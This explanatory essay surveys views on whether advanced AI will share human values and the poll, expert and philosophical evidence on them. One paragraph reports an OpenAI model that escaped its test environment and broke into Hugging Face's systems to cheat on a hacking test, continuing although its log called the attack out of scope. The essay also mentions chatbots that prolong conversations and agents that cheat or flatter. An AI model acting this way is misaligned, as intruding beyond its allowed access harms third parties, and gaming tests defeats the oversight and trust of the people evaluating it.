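# Will Advanced AI Share Human Values? Three Common Views and Why They Persuade

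## The three views and the ideas they turn on

Whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will share human values is a question in philosophy and in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. It concerns what machines that could match or outdo people at most kinds of mental work would try to bring about. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) urged designers to give motives friendly to people to any superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The question has since spread to opinion pages, podcasts and a papal encyclical, partly because companies now intend to build such machines. *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the companies' stated goal as AI "general enough to do anything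 a human can do". The institute, a nonprofit, expects a catastrophe if AI smarter than people arrives this decade.

### Three answers

On the human-uniqueness view, general intelligence belongs to humans alone and machines will remain tools. In *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*, an article for the Catholic magazine Crisis, Eric Sammons (2026) says that general AI will not arrive "any time soon, if ever", and that the experts who predict it do not know what intelligence is. Vinson Palathingal (2026), an entrepreneur, presents AI more clearly as a tool in *Artificial or real, intelligence belongs to humans*. He advises business owners to treat AI like a hundred new digital employees, putting it to work, supervising it and answering for the results. He says machines bring memory, speed and accuracy, while purpose, judgement and ambition stay with people.

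The shared-values view is that a sufficiently advanced AI would share human values, and perhaps hold better ones. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, offered a cautious version in Arab News in October 2026, asking whether intelligence at its highest might favour cooperation, kindness and the reduction of suffering over domination. He presents this only as a possibility, since nobody has observed intelligence on such a scale, and he still takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

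The independence view, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, knowing how clever a mind is would tell an observer very little about what it wants. Matt Lutz, a philosopher who works on the foundations of moral reasoning, defends much the same idea in *AI Alignment Is Impossible*, published in the magazine Persuasion in April 2026. He argues that reasoning shows a creature how best to use the sympathy it already has, but does not create sympathy. Lutz also doubts that any amount of training could reliably supply sympathy where it is missing. The independence view does not require that doubt, so someone can accept the view and still expect engineers to succeed in supplying it.

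### What the words mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and reach goals across many kinds of task. A competent adult shows it in an ordinary week by filling in a tax return, helping a child with homework, calming an upset neighbour and working out why the car will not start. Sammons gives a similar list for a machine, which would do the family's taxes, answer a child's maths questions, diagnose a grandmother's illness and write a sonnet. He compares narrow intelligence to a man who dribbles a basketball better than anyone alive but cannot shoot, pass or defend. Bostrom's example was Deep Blue, a computer that was smart only at chess.

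Writers set different standards for general intelligence, which causes a good deal of confusion. Sammons starts with the tasks that "an educated human" can do, but a sentence later requires matching the smartest human in each field, which hardly any person could do. General intelligence ordinarily means breadth at roughly the level of a capable person, and "superintelligence" is the better word for the higher standard.

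In either case the word refers to ability. Rafizadeh warns readers that he is not using the traditional definition, and he links high intelligence with seeing other people's point of view and disliking needless suffering. Building kindness into the meaning of "intelligence" makes the shared-values view true by definition. But the shared-values and independence sides would still disagree about whether a machine that was superb at science, strategy and persuasion would also be kind, whatever they call that ability.

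A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, contrasts final goals with instrumental goals, which are useful only as steps toward other goals. For example, a student might work weekend shifts in a café to pay for a flight to see her grandmother. If somebody gives her the ticket, she will drop the shifts but still want to make the visit. The distinction matters here because two agents with different final goals can behave alike for years. One shopkeeper gives correct change because he thinks cheating is wrong, and another because he fears losing customers. Nobody can tell them apart by how they treat regular customers, but the second may cheat a stranger who will never come back.

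The independence view needs AIs to have goals only in a thin sense, in which a goal is whatever an agent's choices steer towards. A chess program has no feelings about chess, but its moves lead towards checkmate. Many readers resist the idea that a machine wants anything, and Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, wrote in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* in July 2026 that AIs do not "want" anything at all. Some of this disagreement is only about the word "want". Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, recounts asking ChatGPT why it kept ending its answers with a teaser for the next topic. ChatGPT replied that "want" was a figure of speech, but that "optimization pressure" lay behind the habit.

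Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. Clark defines misalignment as a system pursuing results that its builders did not intend, and his trivial example is a chatbot that stretches a conversation a few turns too long. But if the company profits from long conversations, the chatbot may be doing exactly what the business wants while wasting the user's time. Social Europe's *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, a commentary from October 2026, raises the question of which humans, and whose objectives, AI should align with. It also says a system can be misaligned by departing from the goals people set, violating ethical precepts, or breaking the law. By these standards, a system that faithfully helps a forger follows its user's goals but acts unethically and illegally.

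A more serious case occurred in July 2026, after OpenAI had switched off a model's safeguards and given it a test of advanced hacking. The model got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models and data, to cheat on the test. Jerry Kaplan sees this as obedience, since the model finished its assigned task and reported the results. Social Europe quotes the agents' reasoning log, in which they called the attack "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because the task was otherwise impossible. Both accounts can be right, because the agents pursued the goal people had set them by means those people had not intended.

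The last pair of ideas, moral competence and moral motivation, matters most in the argument over values. Moral competence means knowing moral norms, predicting which acts break them and explaining why. Moral motivation means caring about acting morally, for example wanting to avoid harm. A skilled fraudster has the competence without the motivation. He knows that his victim values her savings, her family and her neighbours' good opinion, and he can tell which request would strike her as wrong and why. He uses all of this knowledge to steal from her.

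Bostrom made the same distinction for machines. He wrote that, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thought, but its designers would decide its original motivations. Lutz points out that AI can already recite Immanuel Kant's principle that one must always treat humanity as an end in itself, but that reciting it is different from treating people that way. Pope Leo XIV argues in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from his encyclical of May 2026, that current systems lack even the competence in any full sense. He writes that they may simulate empathy but do not judge good and evil or understand what they produce. Some philosophers doubt that moral competence can exist without any moral motivation, because they think a sincere moral judgement always brings some motive with it.

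"AI will share our values" can mean several things. It can mean that AI will know our values, which is a claim about moral competence, and the fraudster has that competence. It can also mean that AI will act on our values. This would be robust if human values were among its final goals, but fragile if it respected them only as long as doing so served its other goals, like the shopkeeper who worries about losing customers.

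Or the speaker may mean that AI will hold better values than ours. "Share" is an odd word for this, because an AI with better values would disagree with people wherever they are mistaken. If slaveholders had built a machine that was morally wiser than they were, it would have rejected slavery, and they would have called it misaligned. Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for another. For example, a chatbot that does well in an ethics exam has shown that it knows about ethics, but not necessarily that it holds good values.

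### Too weak or good enough

Lutz opens his essay by saying that there are basically two reasons why AI would not kill everyone. It might be unable to, either because it would not know how or because it could not act on what it knew. Or it might be able to but choose not to, because it cared about human well-being. He calls these the Capacity Constraint and the Moral Constraint, and he asks people who expect no disaster from AI which one they are counting on, perhaps without having noticed.

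The Moral Constraint requires the AI to care enough. Lutz illustrates this with a sewer pipeline in Washington that ruptured and spilled huge amounts of raw sewage after its repair was long delayed, partly out of concern for an endangered local bat. Most people who read the story were incredulous that anyone had put bats ahead of a sewer. They cared about bats a little, but less than they cared about the pipe. A very capable AI that cared about people to the same degree might demolish Phoenix overnight to make room for a solar farm.

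When people draw comfort from the human-uniqueness view, they are relying on the Capacity Constraint. In *Top 10 Reasons AI Will Never Become Superintelligence*, W. M. Briggs writes that computer models are "inherently limited and so will not take over the world", though he does expect bad people to do harm with them. The shared-values view relies on the Moral Constraint, so people who hold it can accept any prediction about how powerful AI will become.

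Arguments for the independence view bear only on the Moral Constraint. If intelligence and goals can vary separately, then great intelligence is no reason to expect kindness, but that doesn't settle whether machines can be highly intelligent. Lutz acknowledges this limit and says he has no particular expertise on what AI will be able to do. The independence view also doesn't rule out the Moral Constraint entirely. Even if intelligence alone doesn't make an AI good, people might still be able to train it to be good. Lutz therefore treats an AI that works out morality by thinking and an AI that learns it through reward and punishment as separate scenarios, and gives a different argument against each.

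The online post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts the reasons for not worrying into five narrower groups, most of which fall on one side or the other of Lutz's division.

| Group in the *Taxonomy* | What its members expect | What they rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzlers | Superintelligence will never arrive, or is very far off | AI being too weak |
| How-skeptics | Superintelligence will arrive but will be unable to take over or destroy the world | AI being too weak |
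| Why-skeptics | Superintelligence will be able to but will not want to | AI being good, or at least harmless, by default |
| Solvabilists | The danger is real and people will solve it in time | Mostly, people making AI good |
| Anthropociders | AI will take over, and this will be a good thing | Neither |

The Fizzlers include people who hold the human-uniqueness view, as well as others who think general AI is possible but distant. The Anthropociders, whose position is better known as successionism, fall outside Lutz's scheme because they do not regard the end of humanity as a disaster.

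### Which views go together

One person can hold both the human-uniqueness view and the independence view, because they answer different questions. The first is about what machines can become, and the second is about how ability and goals relate in any mind. Someone can consistently think that AI will never be general and also that, if it ever were, its intelligence would not determine its goals.

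The computer scientist Peter Denning comes close to this combination. According to InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026), he argues in his book *Turing's Mistake* that machines will never reach human intelligence, because so much of it is know-how that nobody can put into words. Tim Sandle's review of the book, *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* (2026), describes its central question as which parts of human intelligence people should not mistake for computation.

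Denning does not find his answer reassuring. He argues that nobody can align these systems reliably, because people cannot follow their logic and the systems cannot grasp human motives. He fears chaos caused by autonomous machines of low intelligence. Human uniqueness therefore supports the Capacity Constraint only if we also assume that a machine without general intelligence cannot do enormous damage. Briggs accepts that assumption, but Denning rejects it.

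Jerry Kaplan combines the same ideas but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. He calls comparing machines with human performance "a fool's errand", which puts him near the human-uniqueness view. He also says that an AI that improved itself would only get better at pursuing whatever goals people had given it. Its capability would rise while its goals stayed the same, much as someone on the independence side would expect. This reassures Kaplan because he thinks the goals will always come from people.

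Human uniqueness also combines easily with the shared-values view as a fallback, since someone can believe that general AI will not happen and that it would be wise if it did. Shared values and independence are harder to reconcile. They contradict each other if intelligence itself is supposed to produce good values, but not if training or design is supposed to produce them. In a November 2026 debate, *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Liron Shapira and the entrepreneur Craig Kaplan disagreed over whether intelligence makes an AI more thoughtful. Kaplan nonetheless puts the chance of doom at 10% and hopes to reduce it through design, with networks of AIs that check one another's work.

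Most people hold these views by degrees, and the *Taxonomy* points out that partial confidence in several of them can be combined by multiplying. Suppose a woman gives a 60% chance that AI will stay too weak to cause a disaster, and a 70% chance that it will be good enough not to cause one if it does become powerful. Her estimate of the chance of disaster is the chance that both protections fail, 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. The 70% has to be her estimate for a powerful AI, not for current chatbots. If an argument for the independence view persuades her to lower it to 20%, her estimate of the chance of disaster rises to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. If she had been certain that AI would stay too weak, her estimate would be zero whatever she believed about its goals, and she would have little reason to follow the argument about them.

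## How many people hold each view

No published poll seems to include a direct question about whether a superintelligent AI would share human values. Pollsters have asked related questions, such as whether AI thinks as well as a person, whether it can tell right from wrong and whether people will lose control of it. The results give a rough idea of how common each view is, but small changes in wording affect the figures a lot. All the polls below surveyed adults in the United States, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

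### AI compared with human intelligence

Between 16 and 20 July 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. A third (33%) said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The margin of error was about 4 points, so the shares answering "better" and "worse" were roughly level.

Answers varied more when YouGov asked about particular kinds of question. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. The figures were 33% and 28% for complex reasoning, and 25% and 37% for creativity. This is close to the division of labour that Palathingal recommends, in which machines handle memory and accuracy and people keep judgement. Americans who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three than those who rarely or never use it.

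Comparing AI with "the average person" probably raised its rating. About seven weeks earlier, from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) and The Economist ran a poll that compared AI's thinking and reasoning with those of "humans". Only 17% of the 1,604 respondents said AI was better, 21% said it was about the same and 43% said it was worse (sample size from Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*). AI may have improved a little between the two polls, but the wording more likely caused the gap. The word "humans" can make people think of Einstein, while "the average person" is more likely to make them think of a neighbour.

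Other answers in the July poll fit this explanation. Respondents put AI far ahead of the average toddler and well ahead of the average high school student, but only one point ahead of the average college professor. Their opinions of the people named also affected the results. About half said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and about half said the same of Joe Biden.

Opinion has moved slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares answers from 2023 and 2026 on tasks such as driving a car and giving medical advice. The share who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does these tasks about as well as people.

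All of these questions are about current AI, whereas the human-uniqueness view is about what machines could ever do. Someone might think today's chatbots are stupid and still expect their successors to surpass all humans. In a poll for Yahoo from 23 to 27 October 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely five predictions were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
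|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems like curing cancer | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

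At least a quarter of the sample must have thought both of the first two predictions likely, since 61% and 64% add up to 125%. These could just about both be true, because a machine might equal people at every task without beating them at any. It is harder to see how AI could never surpass human intelligence and yet become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, but at least 24% of respondents rated both of those predictions as likely.

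The answer options probably explain much of this. YouGov did not offer "not sure" for these predictions, although it did for most of the other questions in the poll, and 13% chose it when asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be positive or negative. People with no opinion about the five predictions had to call them likely or unlikely, and "somewhat likely" is an easy choice. The poll therefore doesn't show that 61% of Americans hold the human-uniqueness view. The 22% who called the first prediction "very likely" are a better estimate of how many hold that view with any conviction, and even some of them may have agreed with predictions that contradict it.

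Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can mislead in the opposite direction. Americans surveyed in 2023 gave a median guess of two years until general intelligence and five until superintelligence (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). These medians leave out everyone who answered "never", the answer a believer in human uniqueness would give.

The human-uniqueness view also holds that machines will remain tools. The closest survey question to this is in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison report based on a survey of 2,519 US adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. It found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music, "can only do what humans tell them to do", including 7% who strongly agreed. Another 33% disagreed, and a quarter took neither side. The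 survey's introduction had said that some AI technologies can work without human supervision, which may have discouraged a few respondents from agreeing.

### Whether AI can be moral

Americans are much more sceptical of AI's morals than of its intelligence. In a poll of 1,559 US adult citizens for The Economist from 25 to 27 July 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 73% did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11% did. Among adults under 30, the figures were 69% and 22%.

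The level of trust again depends on how the pollster asks. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) had asked 1,099 adult citizens a similar question with graded answers. In that poll, 5% trusted AI a great deal to make ethical decisions and 18% trusted it a fair amount, together about twice the July figure. Another 64% trusted it not much or not at all.

Neither question shows why people distrust AI. Some may think it lacks moral competence, meaning that it doesn't know right from wrong. Others may think it lacks moral motivation, meaning that it knows but doesn't care. Still others may object to any machine deciding moral questions, however good its values, just as a father might think his accountant is a good person and still not want her to choose his children's school.

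In the Wisconsin survey, which asked specifically about competence, only 20% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI can distinguish right from wrong, and 56% disagreed. 26% thought it could distinguish true from false. Yet 65% agreed that generative AI should be "held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have said both that AI can't tell right from wrong and that it should be held responsible for what it decides. People don't usually blame someone for a decision that person couldn't understand, so perhaps many respondents were thinking of the companies that make AI.

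The May–June poll for The Economist included a sentence adapted from Pope Leo's encyclical, without naming him. YouGov found that 83% agreed that AI doesn't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. People who like the pope and people who dislike him agreed at similar rates.

Someone who believes all this about current AI could still hold the shared-values view, which concerns much more advanced systems. Of these polls, only the spring one covered how AI will handle ethics in the future. YouGov asked respondents to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, both now and in ten years. For complex ethical decisions, 10% said AI is better now, and 13% expected it to be better in ten years. The share who said it was or would be worse fell only slightly, from 58% to 56%.

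The answers about ethics are weak evidence against the shared-values view being popular. One might expect a larger change if many people believed that greater intelligence brings better morals, but many respondents apparently expect AI to change little in a decade at anything. The share putting AI ahead rose only from 26% to 28% for scientific research and from 34% to 37% for creating software. It rose more for diagnosing illness, from 22% to 31%, and for driving, from 14% to 22%.

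No survey has asked this question directly, but *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) comes closest. It surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023 about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Respondents rated how far current models had each of 14 capacities, including "understanding human values", "upholding human values" and "maintaining human-safe goals". The question was about the chatbots of 2023, so a respondent could give them low marks on values and still expect a superintelligence to do far better.

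The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike. The three capacities about values and safe goals fell into one group with "being rational" and "thinking analytically", while "seeking power" and "deciding their own goals" fell into another. So people who thought the models reasoned well also tended to think they upheld human values. People also tended to give similar answers about whether the models understood values and whether they upheld them, though a skilled fraudster can understand values without upholding them.

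This pattern would appear if many people found the shared-values view natural, but also if people who like AI simply rated it highly on every pleasant trait. Experiments can better separate these explanations by varying how intelligent an AI seems and then asking participants how moral it is.

### Fear of AI and the independence view

The polls provide even less evidence about the independence view. People can expect disaster from AI without holding this view. In the October 2025 poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced to control, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity, but those figures have the same weakness as the 61%. In May and June 2026, YouGov asked about a starker claim, adapted from AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that all of humanity will be killed if anyone ever builds a superintelligence. Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed.

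People can fear AI without having any opinion about how intelligence relates to goals. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict control of advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and found that 64% wanted an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. Asked to rate possible reasons for not developing it, respondents gave the most support to those about human extinction, people becoming enfeebled and power becoming concentrated. A person who worries about concentrated power may trust the AI's values but distrust its owners. Someone who expects AI to be greedy because people are greedy believes, in effect, that AI will share bad human values.

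### How the sample changes the answer

Survey results also depend on who answers. In November and December 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis asked two groups of US adults the same questions for *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026). They recruited 1,099 people through Ipsos and other survey panels and 1,510 through Prolific, a platform that many researchers use to find participants quickly. The groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For instance, 17% of the first group and 11% of the Prolific group believed that sentient AI already exists. But 25% of each group said that sentient AI is impossible.

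The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and much more familiar with AI. In the panel group, 48% reported none of the AI experiences the survey listed, such as having a conversation with an AI, compared with 16% of the Prolific group. But differences like these didn't reliably explain the gap, so researchers can't remove it simply by adjusting for them. Polls and psychology experiments that recruit participants from different sources may therefore disagree even when both are done carefully.

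### The reasons people gave in 2023

The reasons people give suggest that few think about AI in terms of the three views. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample for their reasons and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed.

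The most common reason, given in 36% of these comments, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Another 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. Only 9% said that AI would stay under human control, and 5% said that it was not capable of such harm, usually because it would have no feelings or awareness. Those last two reasons come closest to the human-uniqueness view. Rethink Priorities' list of themes did not include the idea that a very intelligent AI would be too good to harm people.

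This evidence is now mostly of historical interest, because the AI people had in mind in 2023 was far weaker than today's. The statement's wording also invited people to compare AI with nuclear war, which helps explain why so many did. Rethink Priorities also acknowledged that the reasons people write down may not be what persuaded them.

### AI experts

Experts disagree about these questions too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also invited about 100 PhD students, and found most of his safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship programme he took part in. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

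Field asked them to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five had the strongest links with one another:

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
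| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the others, and Field calls this cluster "AI as controllable tool". People who agreed with one of the last two also tended to agree with the other, and he calls this cluster "AI as uncontrollable agent". He concludes that experts fall into two groups with different views of what AI is. But 43% thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both, and many experts hold some beliefs from each cluster.

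The clusters also don't match the three views neatly. An expert in the "tool" cluster might think that AI will outdo the best human scientists and still be a tool, which is consistent with Jerry Kaplan's argument. None of the nine statements was about whether a more intelligent AI would be more moral, so the survey can't show how many experts hold the shared-values view. It also didn't test belief in human uniqueness directly, though 42% agreed that general AI is too far away to be worth worrying about and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Both figures predate the advances of 2026.

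Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which understates the experts' knowledge, since 37% knew at least a little about it. More of them, 47%, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. But 43% also knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, so some of their unfamiliarity with safety ideas may be due to ordinary specialisation.

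Experts who knew the safety ideas worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it. That may be partly true, but worried people are also more likely to read about safety. Recruiting safety researchers would produce some of the same pattern, because they both know the ideas and worry about them. The link is also modest, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

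Field randomly assigned the experts short articles, which hardly changed their minds, although one article is a weak test of what years of reading might do. About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and he notes that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The 77% who said that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks may therefore be higher than the share among all AI researchers.

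## The case that only humans have general intelligence

People who say that only humans have general intelligence can mean several things. Some mean that no machine will ever match people across the whole range of mental work. Others think a machine might match people without understanding anything it does. A few deny that general intelligence exists in people or machines, which contradicts the claim that humans have it.

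The argument that AI will be too weak to cause a disaster depends on limits to what AI can do. An AI that could design a virus as well as the best biologist would be dangerous whether or not it understood biology. Public arguments often fail to separate performance from understanding. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and the journalist Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Doctorow is describing how a model produces text, and Harper is denying that it understands the text, but neither identifies a task that the models will be unable to do.

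### Doing only what people order

The oldest argument about performance comes from Ada Lovelace. In the notes to her 1843 translation of a French memoir on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. About two in five Americans in the Wisconsin survey agreed with a similar statement about generative AI.

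The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The paper replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought Lovelace had described the machines she knew about, which didn't rule out machines that could originate things. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and the right program, it could have mimicked any other digital computer, including one that did originate things.

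People also say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought the objection came from a mistaken assumption, especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a rule immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, a person can learn the rules of chess from a single page without learning how to beat a grandmaster.

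Turing's most important reply for today's AI was about learning. He suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of writing an adult mind line by line. He predicted that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Developers now train language models in roughly this way, and no programmer wrote the rule that leads a model to one sentence rather than another. Lovelace may have been right about the Analytical Engine, but her remark doesn't fit a machine whose makers can't say how it reaches its answers.

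Turing also collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X included being kind, telling right from wrong, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. People seldom gave reasons for these claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly and good for only one job. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. A man would be reasoning in the same way if he caught a chatbot inventing a book title in 2023 and concluded that computers will never be reliable about books.

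The most direct argument for human uniqueness is religious. It holds that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this limits God's power, since God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine if he saw fit. His reply doesn't show that God would do so. But the doctrine doesn't rule out a machine without a soul that does taxes and diagnoses illnesses, so even a reader who accepts it has little reason to expect AI to stay weak.

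### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas believed that mathematics could settle whether only humans have general intelligence. His argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) relies on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a fixed list of starting assumptions together with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

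1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting points. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system, S.
2. For any such system that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement, G, which amounts to "S cannot prove G".
3. Suppose that S did prove G. S could also check that proof, and so prove that G is provable, which is the opposite of what G says. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G.
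4. G says exactly that, so G is true.
5. A person can follow these steps and see that G is true, but the machine can never produce G. The person can do something the machine can't, so the person's mind is not that machine.

An engineer could add G to the machine's starting assumptions, but the new system would have its own unprovable statement. Lucas argued that the same thing happens even if the engineer adds a procedure that generates such statements endlessly. Turing had already answered an earlier form of the argument by pointing out that people get questions wrong too, and that a mathematician who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines were the same, not which was superior, and that a single difference would show they weren't the same.

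The problem is in the last two steps. The reasoning up to that point proves only that G is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that too. To prove more than the machine, the person has to know that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if the human mind is such a system, people can't prove theirs either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before Lucas published.

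People may also be inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own G, so the argument can't show that people differ from an inconsistent machine. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which people drop when they notice them. He added that a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people don't believe, for example, that they live on Mars. But a contradiction could lie too deep for anyone to notice or use, and machines too can make mistakes and correct them, as today's chatbots often do. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that nobody can write down G for a system without understanding the system in detail. The human mind may be far too complicated for that.

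The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and added that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. Critics have disputed both the logic and the physics. But even if the argument is sound, it should do little to reassure someone worried about powerful AI, because a machine whose only weakness was its own Gödel statement could still run a bank or direct a war. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects, and he admitted that the question on which they fail is "rather niggling, even trivial".

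### Skills that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at Berkeley, argued from ordinary skill in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his view as the claim that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life. People depend on intuition and background know-how, much of which comes from having and using a body. A baker can tell by touch when the dough is ready, but she couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do the same. Denning, whose book appeared this year, makes a similar argument.

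Dreyfus had a strong case against the AI of his time, in which programmers tried to write the rules out by hand. His argument is weaker against machines that learn from examples, because nobody has to put the skill into words for them. Turing had anticipated this point when he distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A driver can know and follow a rule of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, while laws of behaviour describe how a body works whether or not its owner knows them. The lack of a complete list of rules of conduct doesn't show that there are no laws of behaviour.

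Driving is a good test of whether machines can learn skills that nobody can fully explain, since it takes a trained eye and hand. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Machines may still lag in physical skills for which few recordings exist, such as kneading dough, but more data and better robots could change that.

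### The record since 2025

None of these arguments identifies a mental task that machines will never do, and AI scores on one reasoning test rose sharply in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test, ARC-AGI-3, in March. Its paper that month, *ARC-AGI-3*, reported that humans could solve all the test's environments while leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The standard score is the better guide to what the model can do without special help. The perfect score shows that a machine can pass the whole test once engineers have adjusted the software around it.

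Progress in mathematics was similar. When Tier 4, the hardest level of the research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch then declared the level saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

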